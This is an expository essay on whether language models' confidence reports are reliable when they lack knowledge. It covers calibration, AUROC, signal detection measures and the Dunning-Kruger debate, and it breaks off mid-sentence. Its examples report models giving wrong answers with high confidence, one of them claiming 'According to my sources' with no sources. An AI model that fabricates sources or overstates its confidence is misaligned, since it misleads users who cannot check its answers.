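# Can a language model's confidence be trusted when it lacks the knowledge asked about?

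## What a confidence report is and three ways it can fail

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next words in a text by training on a very large body of writing, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. It can also give a level of confidence with each answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defines this confidence as the model's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. The estimate is most useful to people who cannot check the answer themselves, often because the subject is obscure. A model is also least likely to have learned about obscure subjects.

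Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the US television station on which the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted as an example of a rare fact. If a model names the wrong station and adds "95% confident", a user who has never heard of the series sees no reason to look further. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) includes a transcript of a similar, real error. A model from Meta's Llama family was asked for the American composer of the song "Glad to Be Unhappy". It answered Randy Newman, prefaced the name with "According to my sources", and gave a confidence of 0.9. The composer was Richard Rodgers, and the model had no sources. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, regard confident errors as more dangerous than hedged ones because a confident error gives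 the reader no cue to check.

### Four confidence signals

The 0.9 in that transcript is a stated confidence, a probability or phrase the model writes to say how certain it is of its answer. Researchers also use three other confidence signals: the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the agreement among its repeated answers, and the activity inside the network. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing methods into much the same four families.

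Stated confidence is the easiest to get. The prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100 beside the answer, or leaves the model to hedge in words. Words are vaguer than numbers because readers interpret a word like "probably" differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, therefore asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase might convey, and represented the phrase as a spread of probabilities. Stated confidence works through any chat window, so it is the signal most users see. But the number is itself generated text. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, it depends both on whether the model registers uncertainty internally and on whether it puts that uncertainty accurately into words.

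Token probability comes from the way a model writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the *T* tokens it wrote, each one given the question and the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

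This formula gives longer answers lower scores. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, while ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, even though the model was equally confident at every step. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *T*-th root, which returns 0.9 in both cases. For multiple-choice questions, they can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D directly. All of this requires token probabilities, which many providers do not release.

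It measures how likely the model was to write those words, and likely words can be false. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) records a Mistral model that gave 1851 as the founding year of the University of San Diego, with a confidence of 0.976 by this kind of measure. The university was founded in 1949. The measure can also understate confidence in a correct answer, because a model that could phrase the answer in five ways divides its probability among the five.

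Measuring agreement among samples means asking the model the same question several times, with a setting that lets its answers vary. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) draws eight fresh answers and counts how many match the original, so six matches would give a confidence of 0.75. A person or program has to decide what counts as a match, because "1949" and "It opened in 1949" are the same answer. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the prompt asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, but only if it knew the date. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Any one of these dates could pass for a fact, but the disagreement between them suggests the model was guessing. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, but each extra sample costs money and takes time.

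The remaining signal comes from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A researcher collects questions with known answers, records the activations while the model responds, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the response is right. The probe's output on a new question serves as the confidence. This requires full access to the model and labelled examples. Kang and colleagues add that methods trained this way may not work in new domains, which is a problem when the questions of interest are unfamiliar.

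The four readings can disagree. A model's token probabilities may match its accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse, so any claim about "the model's confidence" has to specify which signal it refers to.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. No single answer can show good or bad calibration, because it is a property of a collection. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence, finds in each bin *B* the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

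$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Zero is a perfect score. The figure depends somewhat on where the evaluator draws the edges of the bins.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The usual measure here is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

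*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show how far these two properties can diverge. Model A gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right only 80% of the time, and gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so its calibration error is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. B's answers fall into two bins. The upper bin holds 80% of them, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.05. The lower bin holds the other 20%, with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.60. B's calibration error is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, but its AUROC is 1 because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

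Suppose a user has a hundred answers from each model and time to check twenty. With B, the user checks the twenty answers marked 60%, finds and corrects all twenty errors, and ends with a hundred correct answers. With A, nothing distinguishes the ten errors from the correct answers, so twenty random checks will catch two errors on average, leaving ninety-two correct answers. B gives the better final result, despite being less accurate and worse calibrated, because only its confidence shows which answers to check.

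Some of the literature blurs this point. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time and prefer the calibrated one because, they say, it flags its errors. But Model A is perfectly calibrated and flags none of its errors. They do note elsewhere that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a confidence of 0.7, and *CALIBER* (2026) warns against reading ECE on its own for the same reason.

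Calibration still matters. Someone who takes B's 60% at face value will expect twelve of the twenty doubtful answers to be right, but none is. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a respondent reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, but a user who does not know the pattern will act on the wrong answers.

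However, B's fault is easier to correct than A's. An evaluator who has seen B's record can relabel 95% as 100% and 60% as 0%, which removes the calibration error. Relabelling can't help A, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This may be why Yona and colleagues want evaluators to put discrimination first, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, where people read the number itself. Which measure matters more seems to depend on the decision. Discrimination is enough for picking which answers to check, but deciding whether to stake something on one answer at 80% also requires calibration.

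AUROC is also limited because a model's ability at the task affects how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. A difference in AUROC between two models may therefore only reflect a difference in ability. Psychologists met this problem first and use the measures d' and meta-d' to address it. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews this line of work.

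### Low confidence without ignorance

A low reading does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) distinguishes three situations that call for different responses. Some questions have one right answer that the model does not know, so it should abstain (decline to answer) or look the answer up. Others have several right answers, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that knows both may name the Royalists in four of eight samples and the Parliamentarians in the other four. Agreement is then 0.5, the same as for a model guessing between two names, even though all eight answers are correct. Other questions are ambiguous. "When was the university founded?" cannot be answered until the user says which university, so the model should ask.

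Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world. A single score does not distinguish them. As a result, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the standard approach will predict an error wherever the wording is ambiguous, even if the model has all the relevant knowledge. A fair test of confidence at the limits of a model's knowledge therefore needs clear questions with one answer each.

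Even then, a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", though they know that it was Noah. Kim and colleagues propose a test for the same kind of slip in models. They reword the question without adding hints, vary the instructions and sampling settings, and check whether any version produces the right answer. If one does, the model had the knowledge and failed to apply it. If none does, the knowledge is probably absent or out of reach, but this conclusion is always provisional because another rewording might succeed. In practice, a question counts as unfamiliar, meaning that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, when no version tried produces the right answer.

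### Three failures on unfamiliar questions

A model might answer a hundred familiar questions with 90% confidence and get ninety right, then answer a hundred unfamiliar ones and get thirty right. Its confidence on the unfamiliar questions can fail in three ways.

The model's confidence may stay high on unfamiliar questions. If it still gives 90% to everything, its calibration error on those questions is 0.6. This would be the machine counterpart of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the disputed claim that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. The user relies on answers that are mostly wrong. An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking the model's work, would miss all seventy errors with a rule such as "review everything below 80%". An overall score can hide the problem, because on a test with a thousand familiar questions and only fifty unfamiliar ones, at the same rates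 of success, the model's calibration error would be below 0.03.

Confidence may also stop ranking right answers above wrong ones. Suppose the model's confidence drops to 30% on each of the 100 unfamiliar questions, and 30 of its answers are right. Calibration on that set is perfect, and the user has a fair warning about the set as a whole. But every answer has the same confidence, so an overseer with time to check only twenty can't use it to choose which ones. The pooled figure is misleading here too. Across all two hundred questions the AUROC is 0.81, which looks respectable, but within the familiar and unfamiliar sets it is 0.5, because confidence only separates one set from the other.

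Finally, the model may answer when it should abstain, even if it reports suitably low confidence. In another transcript from *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, a model was asked when Spanish Town became Jamaica's capital. It wrote that it was not sure the town had ever been the capital, but still answered 1704, with a confidence of 0.05. The correct date was 1534.

Researchers differ on how bad this is. Kim and colleagues treat such answers like a plain "I don't know", since the reader gets a warning either way. Yona and colleagues would often prefer the hedged guess, because a model that declines whenever it is unsure also withholds correct answers. Their position is convincing when a person sees the date and the 0.05 together, but much weaker when a program copies the date into a database without the number, because the next reader sees only 1704. Abstention matters most where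 nobody will read the confidence, but even then it withholds correct answers. If the imaginary model declined all hundred unfamiliar questions, it would avoid seventy errors and lose thirty correct answers, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

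## How psychologists measure knowing what you know

Psychologists call people's assessment of their own thinking metacognition. They have studied it with confidence ratings for over a century, usually by giving people a long series of small tasks and asking after each one how sure they are.

Psychologists correct for AUROC's dependence on ability with a pair of measures, d' and meta-d'. Both come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people choose between two possibilities on uncertain evidence. The theory also implies that confidence cannot reflect information the answerer lacks, and most of the later argument depends on this result.

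### Two bell curves and a criterion

Suppose a person studies a list of 500 words. An experimenter then mixes these with 500 new words and shows all 1,000 one at a time, and the person calls each one "old" or "new". Signal detection theory assumes that each word gives the person some amount of evidence, here a feeling of having seen it before, and that the person answers based on this evidence alone. Old words produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies from word to word. A plot of how often each amount occurs shows one bell curve for the new words and another, further to the right, for the old words. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, start with the simplest case, where the two curves have the same width.

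Because the curves overlap, no rule gets every word right. The person must choose a cut-off, called the criterion, and answer "old" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Calling an old word "old" is a hit, and calling a new word "old" is a false alarm.

A high hit rate can come from a good memory or from a habit of answering "old", and the false alarm rate shows which. Say the person has 84% hits and 16% false alarms. On a bell curve, 84% of cases lie above a point one standard deviation below the mean, so the criterion must be one standard deviation below the centre of the "old" curve. Only 16% lie above a point one standard deviation over the mean, so the criterion must also be one standard deviation above the centre of the "new" curve. The two centres are therefore two standard deviations apart. This distance is d' (pronounced "d-prime"), and the general formula is

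$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations from its mean. Here *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) about −1, so d' is about 2.

Now suppose the experimenter offers a bonus for every old word found, and the person lowers the criterion by half a standard deviation. Hits rise to 93%, but false alarms rise to 31%, and accuracy falls from 84% to 81%. d' is still 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, because the person's memory has not changed. The theory's main attraction is that it separates people's ability from their habits in answering. To do so, it assumes that the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which is an approximation.

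If a person favours neither answer, the criterion lies midway between the curves and accuracy depends only on d'. A d' of 2 gives 84% accuracy, a d' of 1 gives 69%, and a d' of 0, where the curves coincide, gives 50%.

### Confidence ratings and meta-d'

Suppose the person also reports high or low confidence after each answer. Psychologists call the choice between "old" and "new" the type 1 task and the judgement of whether that choice was right the type 2 task. In the basic model, the person uses the same evidence for both. Evidence close to the criterion could easily have come from either curve, while evidence far from it on either side probably came from only one, so its distance from the criterion can serve as the person's confidence.

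Maniscalco and Lau work through the example of a person who has a d' of 2 and a criterion midway between the curves, and who reports high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than one standard deviation from the criterion. Over 1,000 words, this person reports high confidence in 500 of the 841 right answers (59%) and 23 of the 159 wrong ones (14%). High-confidence answers are therefore right 96% of the time, compared with 72% for low-confidence answers.

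The d' formula is not a sound measure of metacognition, although some researchers have used it as one by entering rates like the 59% and 14% above. The formula assumes two bell curves, but the evidence for right and wrong answers does not form them, because cutting the original curves at the criterion leaves lopsided pieces. For the person above, the formula gives 1.30. If the same person starts reporting high confidence more readily, from half a standard deviation outwards, the rates become 82% and 42%, and the formula gives 1.12. A sound measure would give the same result both times, because the evidence behind the ratings has not changed.

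Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, instead proposed working backwards from a person's confidence ratings. They imagined an ideal observer who bases confidence on all the evidence behind the answer. Meta-d' is the d' this observer would need to produce the ratings that the real person gave.

For an observer with no leaning towards either answer, the calculation is short. Let *D* be the ideal observer's d', *t* the distance from the criterion at which confidence becomes high, and Φ(*x*) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Then

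$$P(\text{high}\mid\text{right}) = \frac{\Phi(D/2 - t)}{\Phi(D/2)}, \qquad P(\text{high}\mid\text{wrong}) = \frac{\Phi(-D/2 - t)}{\Phi(-D/2)}$$

A second person might also have a d' of 2 but give high confidence to 59% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones. No value of *t* produces this pair when *D* = 2. The formulas do produce it when *D* = 1.4 and *t* = 0.83, so this person's meta-d' is 1.4. A longer rating scale gives more rates than any single *D* can match exactly, so the software finds the value that fits best overall.

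Since meta-d' and d' share a unit, a researcher can divide one by the other:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} = \frac{1.4}{2} = 0.7$$

The M-ratio is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency, the share of the available information that people's confidence ratings use. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating. In the 2012 experiment, which used a visual task, people were close to the ideal but measurably below it. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found a typical M-ratio of about 0.8 in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments that collect confidence ratings.

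The M-ratio and AUROC can rank two people differently. Imagine an expert with a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1.4, and a novice with a d' and meta-d' of 1. The expert's ratings have the higher AUROC, about 0.72 compared with 0.66, but the novice has the higher M-ratio, 1 compared with 0.7. The novice's confidence ratings use all the information the novice has, while the expert's miss 30% of what the expert has. The expert's ratings are still the better ones to rely on, but the M-ratio is more useful for finding out whose self-monitoring needs work.

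Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence whether or not the answer is right. In the model, it depends on where the person places the confidence cut-offs. When the person moved the cut-off from one standard deviation to half of one, the share of answers given with high confidence rose from 52% to 76%, while memory, answers and meta-d' stayed the same. The simplest measure of bias is average confidence. On a scale from "unsure" to "sure", this can only show that one person is more confident than another. If people report probabilities, a researcher can compare their average confidence with their accuracy to tell whether they are overconfident.

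### The limit on an ideal observer

An ideal observer can turn the distance from the criterion into a probability. With the criterion midway between the curves and the evidence at distance *x* from it, the chance of being right is

$$P(\text{right}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d'x}}$$

An observer's chance of being right depends on d' as well as *x*. At a distance of one standard deviation, the chance is 88% with a d' of 2. It falls to 73% with a d' of 1, because the curves lie closer together and more of the evidence at that point comes from the wrong curve. With a d' of 0, the chance is 50% at every distance because the exponent in the formula is always zero.

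The table shows how this affects discrimination. All three observers are ideal, so their confidence ratings use all the evidence behind their answers, and all three report high confidence beyond one standard deviation. The AUROC covers every possible cut-off, so it does not depend on choosing one standard deviation.

| d' | Accuracy | High confidence among right answers | High confidence among wrong answers | AUROC of confidence |
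|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 22% | 0.66 |
| 0 | 50% | 32% | 32% | 0.50 |

The observer in the bottom row has intact self-monitoring, but the evidence for old and new words has the same distribution, so strong evidence for "old" is as likely to come from a new word as from an old one. Fleming and Lau call the correct answers flukes. Guggenmos extends the point to people who know some answers and guess others. Even an ideal observer cannot predict which guesses will turn out right, so AUROC falls as the proportion of guesses rises.

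Poor discrimination among guesses is therefore not a sign of poor self-monitoring. When someone answers questions at chance, 0.5 is the best AUROC they can achieve, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.66 between an easy test and a hard one may not reflect any loss of self-knowledge. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found this pattern in three large datasets with easier and harder versions of the same visual tasks. AUROC rose by more than two standard deviations on average as the tasks got easier. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, likewise found that meta-d' closely followed people's performance on reasoning puzzles, while the M-ratio was unrelated to it.

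However, the limit applies only to ranking answers within a set. An observer can still know that the whole set consists of guesses. If asked for probabilities, the ideal observer in the bottom row would report 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated. In *Metacognitive Information Theory*, Dayan (2023) compares such a person to a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. He calls this forecaster useless, but the listener still gets a fair warning about the set as a whole, as with the imaginary model that gave 30% to every unfamiliar question.

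To report 50%, the observer also needs to know how good their own evidence is, because the formula for the ideal probability contains d', which the evidence on a single question does not reveal. Guggenmos explicitly assumes in his simulations that observers have a reliable estimate of the noise in their own perception. In the table, an observer who lacks this knowledge and keeps the one-standard-deviation rule as d' falls from 2 to 0 still reports high confidence in 32% of answers, even though each has only a 50% chance of being right. A better observer with the same evidence would avoid this failure of self-monitoring. Lack of knowledge therefore excuses an answerer's failure to rank its answers much more than its continued confidence in them.

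The limit depends on two assumptions. The first is that confidence draws on the same evidence as the answer. People sometimes notice a slip just after making it, or even before they have finished, so their confidence used something their answer did not. Dayan simulates this with an "actor" who answers and a "rater" who judges the answer using a noisy copy of the actor's evidence and a separate source. With the actor's d' at 1, the rater's meta-d' is 1.7 when the separate source is weak and 4.5 when it is good, so M-ratios above 1 are possible. The limit still holds if "information" covers everything available by the time of the rating, but how much that is cannot be inferred from the answerer's accuracy alone.

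The second assumption is that all the questions are equally hard. Dayan discusses an extreme alternative in which a person knows 68% of the answers for certain and tosses a coin on the other 32%. Accuracy is again 84%. But this person can be fully confident about the known answers and half confident about the rest, which gives an AUROC of about 0.91, well above the 0.80 in the table. The AUROC is higher because the evidence comes in a form that makes introspection easier, not because the person is better at introspection than the ideal observer in the top row.

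Tests of general knowledge look more like this mixture than like the word list, since people know some facts outright and have no idea about others. The values of 0.80 and 0.66 are therefore a poor guide to what a perfect self-monitor would score on a quiz. The bottom row applies much better, because if nothing in the answerer bears on whether a particular guess is right, no confidence signal drawn from the answerer can pick out the lucky guesses, however many possible answers there are. However, the number of plausible candidates may vary across a set of open questions. A guess between two candidates is more likely to succeed than a guess among twenty, and an answerer who knows how many candidates there are can rank the guesses accordingly. Even that small amount of knowledge would produce an AUROC above 0.5.

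### Where the M-ratio becomes unreliable

The M-ratio is meant to remove the effect of ability from measures of self-monitoring, but it works worst when ability is low. This limits its use for testing whether self-monitoring deteriorates as knowledge runs out.

The M-ratio is unreliable partly because dividing by a small d' magnifies errors in meta-d'. If d' is 0.2, an estimated meta-d' of 0.1 gives an M-ratio of 0.5, and an estimate of 0.3 gives 1.5. The first suggests that half the evidence is lost, and the second that confidence reflects extra information, yet the two meta-d' estimates differ by only 0.2. Errors of this size are normal. With 400 two-choice questions and a true d' of 0.2, the standard error of d' alone is about 0.13, and meta-d' adds its own error. When d' is exactly 0, the ratio is undefined.

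M-ratios are unstable in real data even when d' is well above zero. Among people in the Confidence Database who had completed at least 400 trials with a d' above 0.5, Guggenmos found that about 2.4% had negative M-ratios, which are hard to interpret, and another 4% had values above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the figures were 4% and 10%. He also simulated testing the same people twice. The correlation between the two M-ratios was 0.2 with 250 trials and 60% accuracy, and about 0.8 with 400 to 600 trials and 80% accuracy. He recommends aiming for 80% accuracy. Rahnev suggests keeping d' above 1, which corresponds to about 69% accuracy.

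The M-ratio also still depends partly on ability. In another simulation, Guggenmos held the noise in people's confidence reports constant and varied only how well they could do the task. For people with a moderate amount of noise, the M-ratio fell towards zero as accuracy approached chance. This is probably because ideal confidence values bunch together near 50% when the evidence is weak, so the same noise obscures the small differences between them. An evaluator who saw this fall could easily conclude that self-monitoring fails when people lack knowledge, even though self-monitoring in the simulation had not changed.

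At ordinary levels of accuracy, the M-ratio's remaining dependence on ability is small. Rahnev tested 17 measures of metacognition on six datasets. The M-ratio was on average 0.18 standard deviations lower in the easiest conditions than in the hardest ones, so it slightly overcorrects for ability. It also rose by 0.27 standard deviations when he recoded people's ratings to make them look more confident, although an ideal measure would not change with metacognitive bias. Every measure he tested had some defect. Subtracting d' from meta-d', instead of dividing meta-d' by d', avoids extreme values, but Rahnev and Guggenmos both found that the difference depends much more on ability than the ratio does.

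Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default, alongside at least one other measure. That seems reasonable for the experiments he considers. But he excluded anyone who scored below 60%, because their results are unstable, and Guggenmos found too few people with very low scores to test how the M-ratio behaves at that level. Nearly all the evidence that the M-ratio works comes from people who could do the task.

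Another problem is that mixing easy and hard questions inflates the M-ratio, because telling an easy question from a hard one is simpler than telling a right answer from a wrong one at a single level of difficulty. The person with 68% certain knowledge had such a high AUROC for the same reason. Because of this inflation, both authors warn against comparing M-ratios from tests with different mixtures of easy and hard questions. Rahnev adds that an M-ratio below 1 does not necessarily mean that information was lost on the way to the rating, since other causes, including a cut-off that drifts from trial to trial, can also produce it.

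Finally, meta-d' requires a choice between two options, because d' measures the distance between two kinds of case, such as old and new words. An open question such as "Who composed this song?" doesn't have two kinds of case. In an earlier version of his study of language models, Cacioli treated right and wrong answers as if they were the two kinds. Both d' and meta-d' then came from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forced their ratio close to 1 however well the model monitored itself. He has since dropped the measure for open questions. Servajean and Servajean kept it by giving language models two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, and found M-ratios between 0.5 and 1. That solution is sound, but most of what people ask a language model is not a choice between two options.

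### Confidence as information about correctness

Dayan proposes a measure of how much knowing someone's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether their answer is right. It doesn't assume bell-curve distributions or require a two-choice task.

Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty. If an answerer is right with probability *p*, the entropy of correctness in bits is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

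It is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, since nobody can then predict whether an answer is right, and 0 when the answerer is always right or always wrong. Learning the confidence rating usually leaves less uncertainty than before. The average reduction is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, and dividing it by the original entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes:

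$$\text{information ratio} = \frac{H(\text{correct}) - H(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Dayan illustrates the calculation with a participant who judged the tilt of a faint striped patch 998 times and was right 855 times. He divides the participant's ratings into high and low:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 420 | 415 | 98.8% | 0.093 bits |
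| Low | 578 | 440 | 76.1% | 0.793 bits |
| All | 998 | 855 | 85.7% | 0.593 bits |

The remaining uncertainty is the average of the first two entropies, weighted by the number of answers, which is 0.499 bits. Knowing the confidence therefore removes 0.094 of the original 0.593 bits, a ratio of 0.16.

The two imaginary models from the previous section score at the extremes. Model A scores 0 because its confidence never varied, and Model B scores 1 because its confidence completely separated right answers from wrong ones.

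The ratio works for any task whose answers can be marked right or wrong, including open questions. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (Fitousi, 2025) tests Dayan's measures on a face-matching task and cites another advantage, that they give credit for finer ratings. A person who can reliably tell 80% confidence from 90% conveys more than one who can only report "fairly sure", and the M-ratio cannot directly reflect this.

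But the information ratio still depends on ability. Dayan calculates that an ideal observer with a d' of 1 removes 0.052 of 0.89 bits of uncertainty, a ratio of 0.06. The same calculation for a d' of 2 gives about 0.19, three times as high, even though both observers use all their evidence. The participant's 0.16 is therefore better than it seems, since an ideal observer of similar ability would not have scored much higher. Dayan's second version of the ratio divides by the information that an ideal observer with the same d' would convey. This corrects for ability, but it relies on d' again, so it needs a two-choice task and can give extreme values near chance.

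The information ratio also does not depend on what the ratings mean. If the participant had swapped "high" and "low" on every answer, the ratio would still be 0.16, but anyone who took the ratings at face value would be badly misled. Evaluators therefore have to check calibration separately. Small samples can also inflate the ratio, because chance patterns look like information. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, measuring how much information appears by chance, and subtracting it.

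For open questions, neither AUROC nor the information ratio separates self-monitoring from ability. An older, cruder remedy is to choose questions so that two answerers get the same share right, or so that one answerer does equally well in two subjects, and then compare the AUROCs. Differences in the mix of easy and hard questions can still distort the result. If the matched accuracy is no better than guessing, the comparison can't measure self-monitoring, because every answerer without some other source of information should have an AUROC of 0.5.

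## Whether unskilled people are blind to their lack of skill

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) did much to popularize the idea that ignorance makes people overconfident. It found that the students with the lowest test scores overrated themselves the most, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) lists later examples among medical residents, gun owners, tournament chess players and trainee pilots.

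Most researchers accept that the pattern occurs, but they disagree about its cause. Kruger and Dunning think that unskilled people have particular trouble seeing their own errors. Their critics think the same pattern would appear if everyone, skilled or not, had an equally vague idea of how well they had done.

### Four studies of students

Kruger and Dunning tested undergraduates at Cornell University. For the humour test, students rated thirty jokes, and those whose ratings came closest to the ratings of professional comedians scored highest. The other tests had definite right answers. Students then estimated where they stood among their classmates as a percentile, with 50 as exactly average. The researchers divided the students into four groups, or quartiles, by score, and compared each group's average estimate with its actual standing. The bottom quartiles gave these results:

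| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile | Own estimate of ability | Own estimate of test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | not asked |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 68 | 62 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 61 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 55 | 53 |

The most quoted result comes from eleven students in the logic study, who scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th. On average, they thought they had answered 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly, when they had answered 9.6. Students in the top quartile underestimated themselves, placing their test results at the 68th percentile when they were at the 86th.

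In the logic study, the top and bottom quartiles placed their test results at almost the same percentile, the 68th and the 62nd, although their actual results were 74 percentile points apart. Few of the students seem to have known how they ranked. The low scorers' estimates were much less accurate, but that alone does not show that they had less insight than the high scorers.

### The double-burden account

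Kruger and Dunning's explanation, the double-burden account, is that unskilled people lack the same skills they would need to notice their lack of skill. Someone who believes that "between you and I" is correct will write it and then miss the error when rereading, because the same belief guides both the writing and the checking. People usually choose the answer that seems best to them, so if they cannot see what is wrong with it, they will assume that they did well.

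If the account is right, unskilled people should also be poor judges of other people's work. A few weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked students in the top and bottom quartiles to grade five classmates' papers. The top quartile's grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quartile. After seeing the other papers, students in the top quartile raised their opinion of themselves, while those in the bottom quartile did not lower theirs.

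The strongest test used card puzzles. Each puzzle showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". Students had to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The answer here is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Students in the bottom quartile solved an average of 0.3 of the ten puzzles but thought they had solved 5.5.

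Half the students then received about ten minutes of training in this kind of logic, and everyone went back and marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quartile, trained students correctly judged 9.3 of their ten answers on average, compared with 3.5 for untrained students. The trained students also lowered their score estimates from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

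This is good evidence that people need knowledge of a task to find their errors in it. But teaching people how to solve the puzzles is close to giving them a marking scheme, which most people could use to mark a paper. A defect in self-monitoring would mean that the low scorers had been making poor use of the knowledge they already had, and the experiment does not show whether they had.

Kruger and Dunning also limited their claim in two ways. They applied it to skills that consist mainly of knowledge, such as grammar, and not to skills like golf, where someone can understand the game perfectly and still play badly. They thought that people overestimate themselves only if they know enough to come up with an answer that seems right. Most people asked to translate a Slovenian proverb, for example, know that they can't.

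Dunning's later defence includes examples that do not depend on quartiles. In one, 36 of 95 medical students failed a test of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, but only three of the 36 realised it before they saw a video of their performance. Without a comparison with the 59 who passed, this doesn't show that unskilled people are especially blind to their own performance. If nearly everyone in the class assumed that they had passed, most of those who failed would be wrong even if they had as much insight as those who passed.

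### How equal insight can produce the same graph

Some of the effect comes from using the same test score both to group people by skill and to check their estimates. Suppose that every student in a class has an even chance of getting each of 20 questions right, knows this, and estimates a score of 10. Luck will spread out the actual scores, and the lowest quarter will average about 7. These students will seem to overestimate themselves by about three questions, and the highest quarter will seem to underestimate itself by the same amount. But all the students judged their skill correctly, and both groups would average about 10 on a second test.

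This is regression to the mean: cases picked for an extreme score on one noisy measure tend to score less extremely on another. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call the double use of the score "double-dipping". The remedy is to measure skill on one set of questions and self-assessment on another. In his reply in the same magazine, *The Psychologist*, Dunning cites a 2017 study by Feld and colleagues that did something similar, sorting economics students by their grades in earlier courses and then comparing the students' estimates with their marks in a new exam. The effect was smaller but still present.

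McIntosh and Della Sala replied in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022) that separate tests do not remove every kind of regression, because it occurs between any two measures that are imperfectly related. In their example, the shortest quarter of a group will not also be the lightest quarter, so short people will rank higher on average for weight than for height, even if both are measured perfectly. Self-estimates are also imperfectly related to performance.

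A simple rule shows how far this can go. Suppose that everyone estimates their percentile as follows:

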